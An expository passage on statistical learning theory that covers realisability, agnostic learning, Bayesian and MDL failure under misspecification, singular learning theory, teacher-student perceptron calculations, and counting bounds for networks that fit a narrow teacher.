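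In large classes, it also matters which interpolator the learner picks. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2021) gives an example due to Benedek and Itai. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the class contains the function that is 1 everywhere and every function that is 1 on some finite set of inputs and 0 elsewhere. If the truth is in this class, a single example is enough to learn it. The learner returns the function that is always 1 if the example's label is 1, and the function that is always 0 otherwise. This almost surely gives zero error, because a random input has probability zero of landing in a given finite set. But if the truth is 1 everywhere, the function that is 1 only on the training inputs also fits the training data perfectly, and its population error is 1 however large the training set is.

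### Learning without the assumption

Realisability is often hard to believe. On the island, there may be no rectangle that separates the good papayas from the bad. In 1992, David Haussler generalised PAC learning to arbitrary joint distributions over inputs and outcomes. Building on his model, Kearns and colleagues introduced the term "agnostic learning". They chose the word because designers of algorithms "give up the belief that Nature" has a simple explanation. Their learner has a "touchstone" class T and must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a function h with

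error of h ≤ lowest error in T + ε.

A class may serve as both T and H, but the learner may also return functions from outside T.

The agnostic learning guarantee holds for any distribution, but it only bounds the learner's error relative to that of the best function in the class T. If the labels are coin flips, even the best function in T is at chance, so a learner that always answers 0 does just as well and meets the guarantee. The guarantee therefore holds for random labels but isn't useful for them. To conclude that the error will be low, we still need to know that T contains a function with low error.

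Agnostic learning is also computationally harder. Consider rules that require a list of conditions to hold, such as "the first bit is 1 and the second is 0". If some such rule is correct, a learner can start with every possible condition and delete those that any positive example violates. A single wrong label can make this procedure delete a condition that belongs in the rule. A learner that allows for errors has to find the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels, and Kearns and colleagues gave evidence that no efficient algorithm does this for all distributions. They also proved that, for classes of moderate VC dimension, an efficient agnostic learner would yield an efficient learner that tolerates an adversary who corrupts a fraction of the examples proportional to ε. At the time, researchers had such learners only for very limited classes.

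If computing time is no object, anyone with a learner for the realisable case can build an agnostic one. Hopkins and colleagues do it in three steps:

1. Draw a set of unlabelled inputs, as many as the realisable learner needs, and a separate set of labelled examples.
2. Run the realisable learner on the unlabelled inputs once for every labelling that some function in H could give them, and keep all the resulting predictors.
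3. Return the predictor with the fewest errors on the labelled examples.

The labellings in step 2 include the one that the best function in H gives the unlabelled inputs. When the learner runs on that labelling, its labels come from a function in H, as the realisable case requires. With high probability, it then returns a predictor that disagrees with the best function on at most a fraction ε/2 of inputs. This predictor's error is therefore at most ε/2 above the lowest in H. Step 3 selects it or one nearly as good. If the realisable learner needs n examples, step 3 compares at most 2ⁿ predictors, so the labelled set needs on the order of (n + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples.

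For rectangles and ε = δ = 0.01, the recipe starts with about 5,300 unlabelled papayas and requires up to about 170 trillion runs. Hopkins and colleagues point out that no general reduction of this kind can be efficient unless P = NP, because some basic classes are easy to learn when realisable but NP-hard to learn agnostically, at least for proper learners. One such class is halfspaces, which label an input by the side of a plane it falls on. Online learning, where the learner predicts each label before seeing it, has a similar reduction that tries many possible label sequences. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (2026) notes that many of these are sequences that no function in the class could produce.

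The reduction works even where uniform convergence fails, as in the Benedek and Itai example, so whether a class is learnable does not depend on realisability. The assumption gives a low error in absolute terms, allows smaller samples and, for some classes, makes the computation feasible.

Hanneke and Moran worked out how the assumption affects learning curves. They fix a distribution and study how fast the expected error approaches the lowest error in H as n grows, with constants that may depend on the distribution. The bounds above, by contrast, must hold for every distribution with the same n. Bousquet and colleagues had classified these rates for realisable distributions in 2021, and Hanneke and Moran extended the classification to all distributions.

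| Hypothesis class | Best rate, realisable distributions | Best rate, all distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | e^(−n) | e^(−n) |
| Infinite, without an infinite Littlestone tree | e^(−n) | just short of exponential |
| With an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree | 1/n | faster than 1/√n, but by no fixed margin |
| With an infinite VCL tree | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

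A Littlestone tree is a branching series of questions about labels, where every sequence of answers agrees with some function in the class. For the rules "tasty if the softness is below a", the questions can go on for ever if softness can be any real number, because every answer leaves an interval of possible values of a to split again. If softness and a are both counting numbers, a "no" at softness 7 leaves only the cut-offs up to 7, and the questions soon run out. A VCL tree is similar, but it asks about one input, then two at once, then three, and every combination of answers must be possible.

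The same structures determine the rate in both columns. Dropping realisability slows learning in the two middle rows but does not make any learnable class unlearnable. The constants depend on the unknown distribution, so one cannot use these rates to calculate how many examples to collect.

### When a Bayesian model is wrong

A learner that wrongly assumes realisability may not only fail to reach zero error but also keep choosing a poor function when its class contains a better one. Grünwald and Langford proved in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that this can happen with both Bayesian and minimum description length (MDL) learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over hypotheses, multiplies each one's prior probability by the probability it gives to the observed labels, and rescales the results to get the posterior. An MDL learner picks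 the classifier that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the labels.

To apply Bayes' rule to classifiers, we have to specify how likely they are to err. A common choice is to assume that the best classifier errs with the same probability on every input. Grünwald and Langford built a problem in which this assumption is false. The label is a fair coin flip, and each input is an infinite sequence of bits. Classifier k outputs bit k.

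- Bit 0 is wrong with probability 20% on every example.
- On 30% of examples, the easy ones, all the other bits equal the label.
- On the remaining 70%, the hard ones, each of the other bits is an independent coin flip.

Every classifier except number 0 therefore has a population error of 35%, but there are infinitely many of them. Among n examples about 0.7n are hard, so a given classifier fits them all by luck with probability about 2^(−0.7n), and one of the first 2^(0.7n) or so probably will. If the prior falls only slightly faster than 1/k, naming that classifier takes about 0.7n bits. Classifier 0 takes few bits to name, but listing which 20% of the labels it gets wrong takes about 0.72n bits. The lucky classifier has the shorter description, so MDL selects it. As n grows, MDL selects different lucky classifiers, and the error stays at 35%.

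The full Bayesian learner, which averages over the posterior, does no better in the limit. When the best error in the class is 20%, the construction can push the learner's error to almost 36.1%. A different rule, which minimises a bound on the population error, converges to the best classifier under the same prior. Grünwald and Langford also proved that if the best error in the class is μ, the Bayesian learner's long-run average error is at most the binary entropy −μ log₂ μ − (1 − μ) log₂(1 − μ). This bound is zero when μ = 0, so the failure cannot occur when the distribution is realisable.

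The construction is artificial, but Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found similar behaviour in ordinary regression, where the labels are real numbers. For half of their data, x was spread evenly between −1 and 1 and y was pure noise around zero. The other half lay at x = 0, y = 0. The best prediction is zero everywhere, and the simplest model in their set could express it, but all the models wrongly assumed the same amount of noise at every x. With 100 points and polynomials of degree up to 50, Bayesian averaging produced a wiggly curve that predicted badly. The same method did very well when trained only on the noisy half.

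A Bayesian learner can go wrong even when its class contains the correct function, because its assumptions about the noise may be wrong. In Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments, the posterior moved to more and more complex models as the sample grew. They obtained good predictions by raising the probability of the data to a power below 1, about 0.4 in the polynomial example, which gives the data less weight relative to the prior. They showed the failure in simulations, without a proof, and wrote that its occurrence in real data needed further study.

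### Realisability in singular learning theory

Neural networks raise a further problem for Bayesian theory, because many parameter settings compute the same function. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for such models. A model is regular if a single parameter setting is best and the expected loss rises quadratically from it in every direction, and singular otherwise. Watanabe's theory says that the expected loss of Bayesian prediction approaches the lowest loss in the model, L₀, as

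L₀ + λ/n.

λ is half the number of parameters in a regular model. In a singular model, it depends on the shape of the set of best parameters, and 2λ acts as an effective number of parameters.

Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, asked when this law holds. Let p₀ be the best distribution in the model and p_w the one with parameters w. He required that, near the best parameters,

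loss of w − L₀ ≥ A · D(p₀‖p_w)

for some positive constant A, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. He called such problems renormalisable. The condition means that distributions which differ noticeably from the best one must also have a noticeably higher loss. If p₀ is the true distribution, the two sides are equal with A = 1, so a realisable problem always qualifies. A regular one does too. A problem that is neither may or may not.

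His counterexample has a single parameter, a. The data come from a round Gaussian centred at the origin of a plane, while the model contains only Gaussians of the same shape centred at (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)). The squared distance between the two centres is a⁴ + 1, so a = 0 is best, but near a = 0 the model's centre moves almost along a circle around the true one. The distributions there differ from the best by about a²/2, yet their loss is only a⁴/2 higher, so no constant A works as a approaches zero, and it is hard to tell these parameters apart from the data. The expected loss of a parameter drawn from the posterior then approaches L₀ at the rate n^(−2/3) instead of 1/n, which is a hundred times larger at a million examples.

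Large networks are singular, so the theory cannot rely on regularity for them. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) states that a closely related condition does not hold in general when a problem is both singular and unrealisable. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) lists realisability among its assumptions and names renormalisability as the way to relax it. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), which develops a version of λ near a trained network's parameters, acknowledges that it is unclear how reasonable the corresponding condition is for real data.

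## Teacher and student perceptrons: random labels against labels from a rule

A perceptron is a neural network with a single neuron. It computes sign(w · x): it multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. It is simple enough that mathematicians and physicists have worked out what happens when the same student perceptron learns from random labels and when it learns from a teacher's labels.

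In the standard version, the teacher is another perceptron, with unknown weights w*, that labels each input x as sign(w* · x). The student's class contains the teacher, so the problem is realisable. Each input consists of N independent random numbers. The results depend on α = n/N, the number of examples per weight, and they become exact as n and N grow with α fixed.

### The version space and its volume

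Multiplying all the weights by a positive number leaves the output unchanged, so we can treat every weight vector as a point on a sphere. An example (x, y) rules out the half of the sphere where w · x has the wrong sign. The version space is what remains after n examples, the set of all weight vectors with zero training error. In the 1980s the physicist Elizabeth Gardner proposed calculating its volume,

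V = ∫ Πᵢ Θ(yᵢ w · xᵢ) dw,

where Θ is 1 for a positive number and 0 otherwise, and the whole sphere has volume 1. V is therefore the probability that a perceptron picked at random fits the training set.

V shrinks exponentially with N, so the quantity averaged over training sets is (1/N) ln V. Averaging V itself would be easier but can mislead, because a few unusual training sets with very large version spaces may dominate the result. Physicists calculate the average of the logarithm with the replica method, which comes from the theory of disordered magnets and is not rigorous in general. Mathematicians have since proved its predictions for a perceptron student that is given the distribution of the teacher's weights, as Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) report in *Neural networks*.

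Random labels and a teacher's labels shrink the version space differently. Suppose a new input splits it into a fraction f that answers +1 and a fraction 1 − f that answers −1. A coin flip keeps each part with probability 1/2, so on average half the volume survives, whatever f is. Now suppose that the teacher's weights came from the uniform distribution on the sphere. Given the examples so far, the teacher is equally likely to be anywhere in the version space, so it answers +1 with probability f. The surviving fraction is on average

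f² + (1 − f)²,

which is at least 1/2. It is also the probability that a student picked at random from the version space agrees with the teacher about the new input. So as the student gets better at predicting, each new example removes less of the version space. With random labels, the student never gets better, and the average volume keeps halving.

### How many random labels fit

For random labels, an exact count is available. If every N of the n inputs are linearly independent, perceptrons can produce

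C = 2 · Σₖ (n−1 choose k), for k from 0 to N − 1,

different labellings of them. Kinzel (1997), in *Phase transitions of neural networks*, traces this formula to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli, and Thomas Cover made it well known in the 1960s. Dividing by the 2ⁿ possible labellings gives the probability that some perceptron fits random labels, which equals the probability that n − 1 coin flips produce fewer than N heads. This is 1 up to n = N, so the VC dimension is N. At n = 2N it is exactly 1/2, and for large N it drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 close to that point. The capacity for random labels is therefore α = 2, twice what the VC dimension suggests.

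Kinzel gives an example with 250 randomly labelled points in 200 dimensions. The probability that no perceptron fits them is about 4 · 10⁻²³, and a simple training algorithm found one that fits.

The capacity is lower if each weight can only be +1 or −1. There are 2ᴺ such students, and each fits n random labels with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected number that fit is 2^(N−n). Above α = 1 this number goes to zero. Krauth and Mézard calculated in 1989 that the version space is usually empty above about α = 0.83. Between 0.83 and 1, the expected number is large only because rare training sets have a great many solutions.

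### How the student closes in on its teacher

A teacher always fits its own labels, so the version space never becomes empty. To find the student's error, let θ be the angle between w and w*. For Gaussian inputs, only the part of x in the plane of these two vectors affects the outputs, and it is equally likely to point in any direction in that plane. The two perceptrons disagree for a fraction θ/π of the directions, so

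population error = θ/π = (1/π) arccos R,

where R, the cosine of θ, is called the overlap. In many dimensions, two random vectors are almost perpendicular, so an untrained student has an error of 1/2.

We can estimate how the error falls by averaging the volume itself. The part of the sphere at angle θ from the teacher has a volume of roughly (sin θ)ᴺ, and a student there fits all the examples with probability (1 − θ/π)^(αN). The first factor favours angles near 90°, where most weight vectors lie, and the second favours small ones. Their product is largest where

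tan θ = (π − θ)/α.

When α is large, θ is close to π/α and the error is close to 1/α. The replica calculation also gives an error proportional to 1/α, but with a smaller constant. For a perceptron with continuous weights, the error does not reach zero at any finite α.

The table applies these formulas to a perceptron with 200 weights.

| Examples | α | Probability that some perceptron fits random labels | Approximate error of a student that fits a teacher's labels |
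|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 100% | 35% |
| 250 | 1.25 | almost 100% | 33% |
| 400 | 2 | 50% | 27% |
| 500 | 2.5 | about 4 in a million | 24% |
| 2,000 | 10 | less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰ | 9% |

With 250 examples, a student perceptron can reach zero training error on either random labels or a teacher's labels. A student trained on random labels misclassifies about half of all new inputs, while one trained on a teacher's labels misclassifies about a third. Only the second student has learned anything, but we can't tell the two apart from their training error. With 500 examples we almost certainly could, because a perceptron can no longer fit the random labels.

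### The jump to perfect generalisation

When the weights of both teacher and student can only be +1 or −1, the error does not fall smoothly to zero. The number of students with overlap R is about e^(N s(R)), where

s(R) = −((1+R)/2) ln((1+R)/2) − ((1−R)/2) ln((1−R)/2).

Multiplying by the probability that such a student fits all the examples gives an expected number of

exp( N [ s(R) + α ln(1 − (1/π) arccos R) ] ).

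For α above about 1.45, the expression in square brackets is negative for every R below 1, so the teacher is almost certainly the only weight vector that fits. As α increases, the last other vectors to be ruled out have an overlap of about 0.7 with the teacher and an error of about 25%. No students with small errors remain, because binary weights cannot be changed by small amounts. Flipping just 1% of the teacher's weights produces an error of about 6%, and there are too few such vectors for any to fit all the examples.

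This estimate again averages over training sets, and rare sets inflate it. In 1990 Györgyi, and separately Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, calculated the typical behaviour and found that the jump comes earlier. *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) puts it at α = 1.245. Below that value exponentially many students fit a teacher's labels, and above it only the teacher does. At α = 1, then, usually no binary student fits random labels, but a huge number still fit a teacher's labels, and most of these make many errors on new inputs.

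A student may fail to find the teacher even when it is the only solution, and the known algorithms do badly for α between about 1 and 1.5.

These calculations describe a student picked at random from the version space, but training may not produce a typical student. Baldassi and colleagues found that typical solutions are isolated, meaning that no other solution differs from them in only a small fraction of the weights. The teacher is isolated too, and only its lower error distinguishes it from them. Practical algorithms instead found solutions in rare, dense clusters, and these generalised better than typical ones.

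### A teacher that the student cannot match

The student's class may not contain the teacher. Sporre, in *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, studied a teacher with M inputs and a student that sees only N of them. The hidden inputs add a term to the teacher's sum that the student cannot predict, and it has the same effect as Gaussian noise. If γ = √(N/M), the student's error is

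(1/π) arccos(γR),

where R is now the overlap on the inputs they share. Even a student that matches all the shared weights has an error of (1/π) arccos γ, which is 25% if it sees half of the inputs.

With such a teacher, the version space becomes empty at some finite α. As the teacher grows, this α approaches 0.83, the capacity for random labels. Labels from a fixed rule can therefore look completely random to a student that sees too little of the input, although a student with all M inputs could learn the rule.

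The jump to perfect generalisation is also sensitive to a mismatch between teacher and student. In Sporre's calculation for binary weights, the jump disappears once the teacher has about 1% more inputs than the student. The error then falls gradually towards its lowest possible value, which is about 3% in that case. With a smaller mismatch, the error still drops suddenly, but not all the way to its lowest possible value.

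A perfect fit can be harmful when the student can't represent its teacher. In *Learning by dilution in a Neural Network*, López and Kinzel considered a student with fixed random weights of +1 or −1 that can learn only by deleting some of them. The teacher keeps all its weights. If the student keeps 30% of its weights and fits as many examples as it can, its overlap with the teacher is about 0.32, which corresponds to an error of about 40% on new examples. If the weights to keep were chosen using knowledge of the teacher, the overlap could reach 0.55, an error of about 32%. López and Kinzel call this overfitting, and found that allowing some training errors overcomes it.

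### Are the inputs too simple?

A common objection to this theory is that real inputs are not independent random numbers. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, and randomly chosen pixel values almost never look like a photograph. Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, cite estimates that MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, vary in only about 14 independent ways, and that CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values, vary in about 35.

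Goldt and colleagues proposed the hidden manifold model, which starts with a small set of Gaussian numbers called the hidden coordinates. A fixed matrix and a nonlinear function turn these into a much longer input for the student. The teacher computes the label from the hidden coordinates, which the student does not receive. The components of the input are correlated and need not be Gaussian, but Goldt and colleagues showed that the weighted sums entering the neurons become Gaussian in large networks. They could therefore still calculate how a student with one hidden layer learns, provided that it is trained on each example only once.

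To compare the model with real data, Goldt and colleagues repeated Arpit and colleagues' test, in which some real images were consistently easy for networks after one pass of training and others were consistently hard. The same pattern appeared with hidden-manifold data and with labels that a teacher computed directly from the correlated inputs. It did not appear when a teacher labelled independent Gaussian inputs. All three teachers were too large for the student to match, so this mismatch alone does not create easy examples. Randomising the labels removed the pattern for every kind of input. Easy and hard examples therefore seem to require both structured inputs and labels that depend on them.

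Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, fitted a teacher-student model to real images. Their student was a linear model on top of fixed features, such as the outputs of a trained network's hidden layer. The theory assumes Gaussian features with the covariances measured in the data. For ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights, the theory closely predicted the training and test errors for classifying MNIST digits as odd or even. It was equally accurate on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, for separating clothes worn above the waist from those worn below it.

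This success is weak evidence that a simple teacher produced the real labels. Loureiro and colleagues proved that every linear teacher that fits the whole dataset gives the same prediction, because the formulas depend only on the labels and the student's features. With enough features, such a teacher also exists for shuffled labels. Ridge regression also depends only on averages and covariances, so other differences between images and Gaussian data don't affect it.

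The same method failed when used to predict classification error instead of squared error. It also failed for logistic regression, a standard classification method, on real CIFAR-10 images, but it worked for artificial images from a generative network with labels from a teacher network. Even for ridge regression, the predicted error diverged from the measured error as the training set approached the size of the full dataset. A student in the model can eventually recover its teacher and reach zero error, but the error on real data stayed above zero.

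The results for random labels depend much less on the inputs. Cover's threshold of α = 2 requires only that the inputs be in general position, a condition that real data can meet after suitable preprocessing. Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) compared the lowest achievable training loss in *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*. They put random labels on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, passed the images through standard feature maps, and obtained the same loss curves as for Gaussian inputs. They also proved that this match holds for certain mixtures of Gaussian clusters.

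This universality has limits when the labels come from a rule. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) gives conditions under which replacing the inputs with Gaussian ones changes a linear model's performance. With squared loss, performance can stay the same even when the model's outputs are no longer Gaussian, which fits with the success of ridge regression on real images.

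### Deeper networks and sequences of tokens

Extending the exact theory beyond one neuron is difficult. Gabrié and colleagues describe deeper teachers and students, with all layers growing in proportion to each other, as a major challenge. Ariosto (2024) made partial progress in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*, first by bounding the generalisation error of deep networks with an optimised last layer. The bound depends on the size of that layer instead of the total number of parameters. Ariosto also derived a formula for the error of a network with one hidden layer on regression tasks, when its width grows in proportion to the number of examples, but obtained only approximate expressions for deeper networks.

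Bocchi, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization properties of the token perceptron*, extended the perceptron in a different direction, towards language models. These models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token by a list of d numbers. The token perceptron multiplies the token at each of N positions by its own d × d matrix and adds up the results. In one version of the problem, the label is the exact direction of the teacher's output. Each example then provides d − 1 equations for the Nd² weights, so the student recovers the teacher exactly once the number of examples per position exceeds

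d²/(d − 1).

For d = 10, this is about 11. The classical perceptron is the case d = 1. There, a label gives only the sign of the teacher's output and no equations, and the student never recovers the teacher exactly.

The number of random labels that a token perceptron can fit depends on what counts as a fit. If the output only has to lie on the same side as the label, the limit is 2d² examples per position, or 200 for d = 10. If the output has to point almost exactly along the label, the limit is about d²/(d − ½), or 10.5. This stricter limit is close to the number of examples at which a teacher's labels would leave the student only one solution.

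Real language models produce outputs from a finite vocabulary, so Bocchi and colleagues also studied labels that give only the vocabulary item closest to the teacher's output. As in the classical perceptron, such a label narrows down the possible weights but doesn't give an equation they must satisfy. The best possible student first learns the directions in which the vocabulary varies most, even if the teacher favours no direction. The model still draws tokens independently, unlike the words of a sentence, and keeps the vocabulary's representation fixed during training.

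## Why a small teacher makes most fitting networks generalise

Physicists can calculate a perceptron's learning curve almost exactly. Deep networks are too complicated for that, but a cruder argument still gives a guarantee for them. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) considered a narrow teacher and a much larger student. They proved that, given enough examples, most of the student's parameter settings that fit the teacher's labels also predict new labels well. The number of examples needed depends mainly on the size of the teacher.

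Their main theorem covers two classes and noiseless labels. As in the perceptron calculations, the student is drawn at random from all the networks that fit, so the theorem describes fitting networks in general rather than the particular ones that SGD finds.

### Drawing networks until one fits

A procedure called Guess and Check makes the random pick:

1. Choose a prior over the student's parameters, for instance one that makes all settings equally likely.
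2. Draw networks h₁, h₂, h₃, … independently from the prior.
3. Return the first one that labels every training example correctly.

Chiang and colleagues experimented with this procedure in 2023, but it is only practical for training sets of up to a few dozen examples. In Bayesian terms, the network it returns is a draw from the posterior if any network that makes a training error is given zero likelihood. The procedure favours good networks over bad ones only through its check on the training set.

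A student is teacher-equivalent if it agrees with the teacher on a new input with probability 1. Let p̃ be the probability that a network drawn from the prior is teacher-equivalent. Buzaglo and colleagues proved that if p̃ is below 1/2, δ is below 1/5 and the number of examples satisfies

n > (−ln p̃ + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε,

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, Guess and Check returns a network with a population error of at most ε. The proof turns the problem into one about a finite class. Imagine that someone writes down the whole sequence of draws before anyone collects the training set.

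1. The probability that none of the first T draws is teacher-equivalent is (1 − p̃)ᵀ, which is at most e^(−p̃T). For T of about ln(2/δ)/p̃, this is at most δ/2.
2. A teacher-equivalent network fits every training set. If there is one among the first T draws, Guess and Check stops there or earlier, so it returns one of these T networks.
3. The T networks are a finite class that does not depend on the training set. By the finite-class theorem, if n ≥ (ln T + ln(2/δ))/ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ/2 no network among them with an error above ε fits.
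4. Since ln T is about −ln p̃ + ln ln(2/δ), the term 3 ln(2/δ) is enough to cover everything except −ln p̃.

The number of functions that the student can compute does not appear in the result. If one random network in a million is teacher-equivalent, about 600 examples are enough for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. The returned network will often be one that fits the examples without being teacher-equivalent, but so few networks are drawn before the first teacher-equivalent one that a bad network among them is unlikely to fit.

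A similar bound describes the whole set of fitting networks. If 6 ln(2/δ) replaces 3 ln(2/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, less than a fraction δ of the fitting networks, weighted by the prior, have an error of ε or more. This follows from applying the theorem with δ² in place of δ. The share of such networks is then at most δ² on average over training sets, so by Markov's inequality it reaches δ for at most a fraction δ of training sets.

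A standard PAC-Bayes bound also depends on −ln p̃, but it bounds the average error of the fitting networks. Extending this to nearly all of them with Markov's inequality multiplies the required number of examples by about 1/δ, or 100 for δ = 0.01, whereas the direct proof adds only a logarithmic term.

### Counting the students that copy the teacher

To apply the theorem, we need a lower bound on p̃. Buzaglo and colleagues assume that every parameter takes one of Q values, including zero, and that the prior makes all of them equally likely. This resembles a computer that stores each parameter in a few bits. If a student reproduces the teacher whenever k of its parameters have particular values, whatever the others are, then p̃ is at least Q^(−k), and so

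−ln p̃ ≤ k ln Q.

The teacher and the student have the same number of layers, L. Layer l has d*ₗ neurons in the teacher and dₗ in the student, and both networks have d₀ inputs. Each neuron adds a bias to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies an activation function σ, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. (The output neuron takes the sign instead.)

In a plain network of this kind, the first d*ₗ neurons of each student layer can copy the teacher's. They need the teacher's weights and biases, and they must ignore the spare neurons in the layer before, so their weights from those neurons must be zero. The spare neurons can then compute anything, because nothing they compute reaches the output. Each copy in layer l has dₗ₋₁ incoming weights and one bias, all with required values. The total is

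k = Σₗ d*ₗ(dₗ₋₁ + 1).

A scaled-neuron network has one more parameter per neuron, which multiplies the weighted sum before the neuron adds its bias. Common techniques such as batch normalisation include a similar factor. If a spare neuron's scale and bias are both zero, its output is σ(0), which is zero for ReLU and many other activation functions. All the weights into and out of that neuron are then free. Counting the weights between copies, plus a scale and a bias for every neuron in the student, gives

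k = Σₗ (d*ₗd*ₗ₋₁ + 2dₗ).

In the plain network, each spare neuron adds one required value for every copy in the next layer, because its connection to each copy must be switched off separately. In the scaled network, it adds only two, regardless of the number of copies. Scaling therefore reduces the number of required values more when the teacher's layers are wider, although it can help even when the teacher is narrow.

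### A worked example

Take a student with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and a single output. The teacher has two hidden layers of 10 neurons. Parameters have 16 levels, which takes four bits each, and the target is ε = 0.05 with δ = 0.01. For the scaled student, the required values are:

- layer 1: 10 · 100 + 2 · 1,000 = 3,000
- layer 2: 10 · 10 + 2 · 1,000 = 2,100
- output: 1 · 10 + 2 · 1 = 12

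The total is 5,112. Multiplying by ln 16 ≈ 2.77 gives −ln p̃ ≤ 14,173, so the number of examples is (14,173 + 16)/0.05, or about 284,000.

The table compares this with other ways of counting. The top and bottom rows show the result of applying the finite-class theorem to every setting of a scaled-neuron network.

| Networks counted | Parameters counted | Examples required |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 1,105,002 | 61 million |
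| Copies of the teacher in a plain student | 12,021 | 667,000 |
| Copies of the teacher in a scaled student | 5,112 | 284,000 |
| All networks with the teacher's widths | 1,152 | 64,000 |

The scaled student needs about four times as many examples as a learner that is given the teacher's widths and searches only networks of that size. The student has 1.1 million parameters, or about four per example, so a bound based on counting all possible students is vacuous at this sample size.

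Of the 5,112 required values, 1,152 describe the teacher and 3,960 switch off the 1,980 spare neurons. In the plain student, it takes 9,900 values to separate the spare neurons in the first hidden layer from the ten copies of teacher neurons in the second. Separating the second layer's spare neurons from the output takes only 990, because there is only one output neuron. The student has a million weights between its hidden layers and the teacher has 100. The plain construction fixes 10,000 of the student's million, which is the geometric mean of the two counts.

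If both hidden layers of the student had 2,000 neurons, the bound would rise to about 506,000 examples for the scaled student and 1.28 million for the plain one. A bound based on counting all students would be 233 million. Widening the student therefore still raises the bound, but by much less than the student's number of parameters suggests.

With a million examples, the same calculation guarantees an error of at most about 1.4%. With fewer than about 14,000, it gives no guarantee. Once there are enough examples, the share of fitting networks with high error falls very quickly. With 300,000 examples, networks with an error of 5% or more make up less than 10⁻⁵⁹ of the fitting ones, except on a similarly tiny fraction of training sets.

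These figures are upper bounds, and the true requirement may be much lower. The count includes only students whose copy of the teacher is in the first ten positions of each hidden layer. Allowing any positions in any order multiplies the number of copies by about 10⁶⁰ but lowers the requirement by only about 1%. Nobody could run Guess and Check on this example. The lower bound on p̃ is about 10⁻⁶¹⁵⁶, which guarantees only that finding a copy takes at most about 10⁶¹⁵⁶ draws on average.

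A narrow teacher is also limited in what it can compute. If its first hidden layer turns 100 inputs into ten weighted sums, changes in the other 90 directions do not affect its output. Buzaglo and colleagues reply that many real datasets vary mainly in a few directions, and that depth allows narrow networks to compute complicated functions. The restriction also matters less for convolutional networks, since colour images have only three input channels. Buzaglo and colleagues derived similar bounds for these networks, with channels in place of neurons, and used them to estimate how small a teacher for ImageNet would have to be.

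They also allow for a teacher that is sometimes wrong. Suppose its population error is ε*, and Guess and Check accepts the first network with a training error of at most ε* + ε. The returned network then has an error of at most ε* + 2ε if there are about

(−ln p̃ + 3 ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²)

examples. To stay within five percentage points of the teacher's error, the scaled student in the example would need about 11 million. As in the finite-class theorems, giving up realisability replaces 1/ε with 1/ε².

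### Redundant parameters

A prior over parameters determines a prior over functions. The probability of a function is the total probability of the parameter settings that compute it. If many more settings compute some functions than others, a uniform prior over parameters is far from uniform over functions.

Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate this with computer programs. Suppose a student's parameters are a string of C bits, which a machine reads as a program. The machine stops reading at the first "END" marker and ignores all later bits. If the string contains no valid program, the student outputs 0 for every input.

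Let C be 1,000, and suppose the teacher is a program of 20 bits, including the marker. Any string that begins with those 20 bits computes the teacher, whatever the other 980 bits are. There are 2⁹⁸⁰ such strings out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so a random string computes the teacher with probability at least 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, Guess and Check needs about 600 examples, whereas a bound that counts all 1,000-bit strings gives about 14,000. If the strings had a million bits, Guess and Check would still need about 600, but the counting bound would rise to about 14 million.

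Spare neurons in a network have the same effect as the ignored bits. In the worked example, a scaled copy of the teacher leaves 1,099,890 parameters free, so at least 16^1,099,890 settings compute the teacher's function. Far fewer settings compute a function that needs every neuron. Drawing settings at random therefore favours functions that a narrow network can compute, although nothing in the prior explicitly favours them.

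One can also build in such a preference directly. The shortest-description rule, a form of MDL learning, returns the predictor with the shortest description among those that fit. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains why this works when the descriptions form a prefix code, meaning that no description is the beginning of another. At most 2ᵏ predictors can then have descriptions of k bits or fewer. If the teacher has a k-bit description, the rule never returns anything longer, because the teacher itself fits. The finite-class theorem applies to these 2ᵏ predictors and gives

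n ≥ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For the 20-bit teacher, this is about 370 examples. The figure of 600 for Guess and Check is higher only because of the terms that contain δ. Random drawing learns from nearly as few examples as a rule that searches for short programs, but it relies on redundancy to favour short programs.

The shortest-description rule has to measure the length of the program up to its marker, not the whole parameter string. All 1,000-bit strings are equally long and equally probable, so choosing the most probable string would not favour one fit over another. The rule would then have only the guarantee for all 1,000-bit strings, which requires about 14,000 examples. Guess and Check avoids this problem because how often it finds a function depends on how many strings compute that function.

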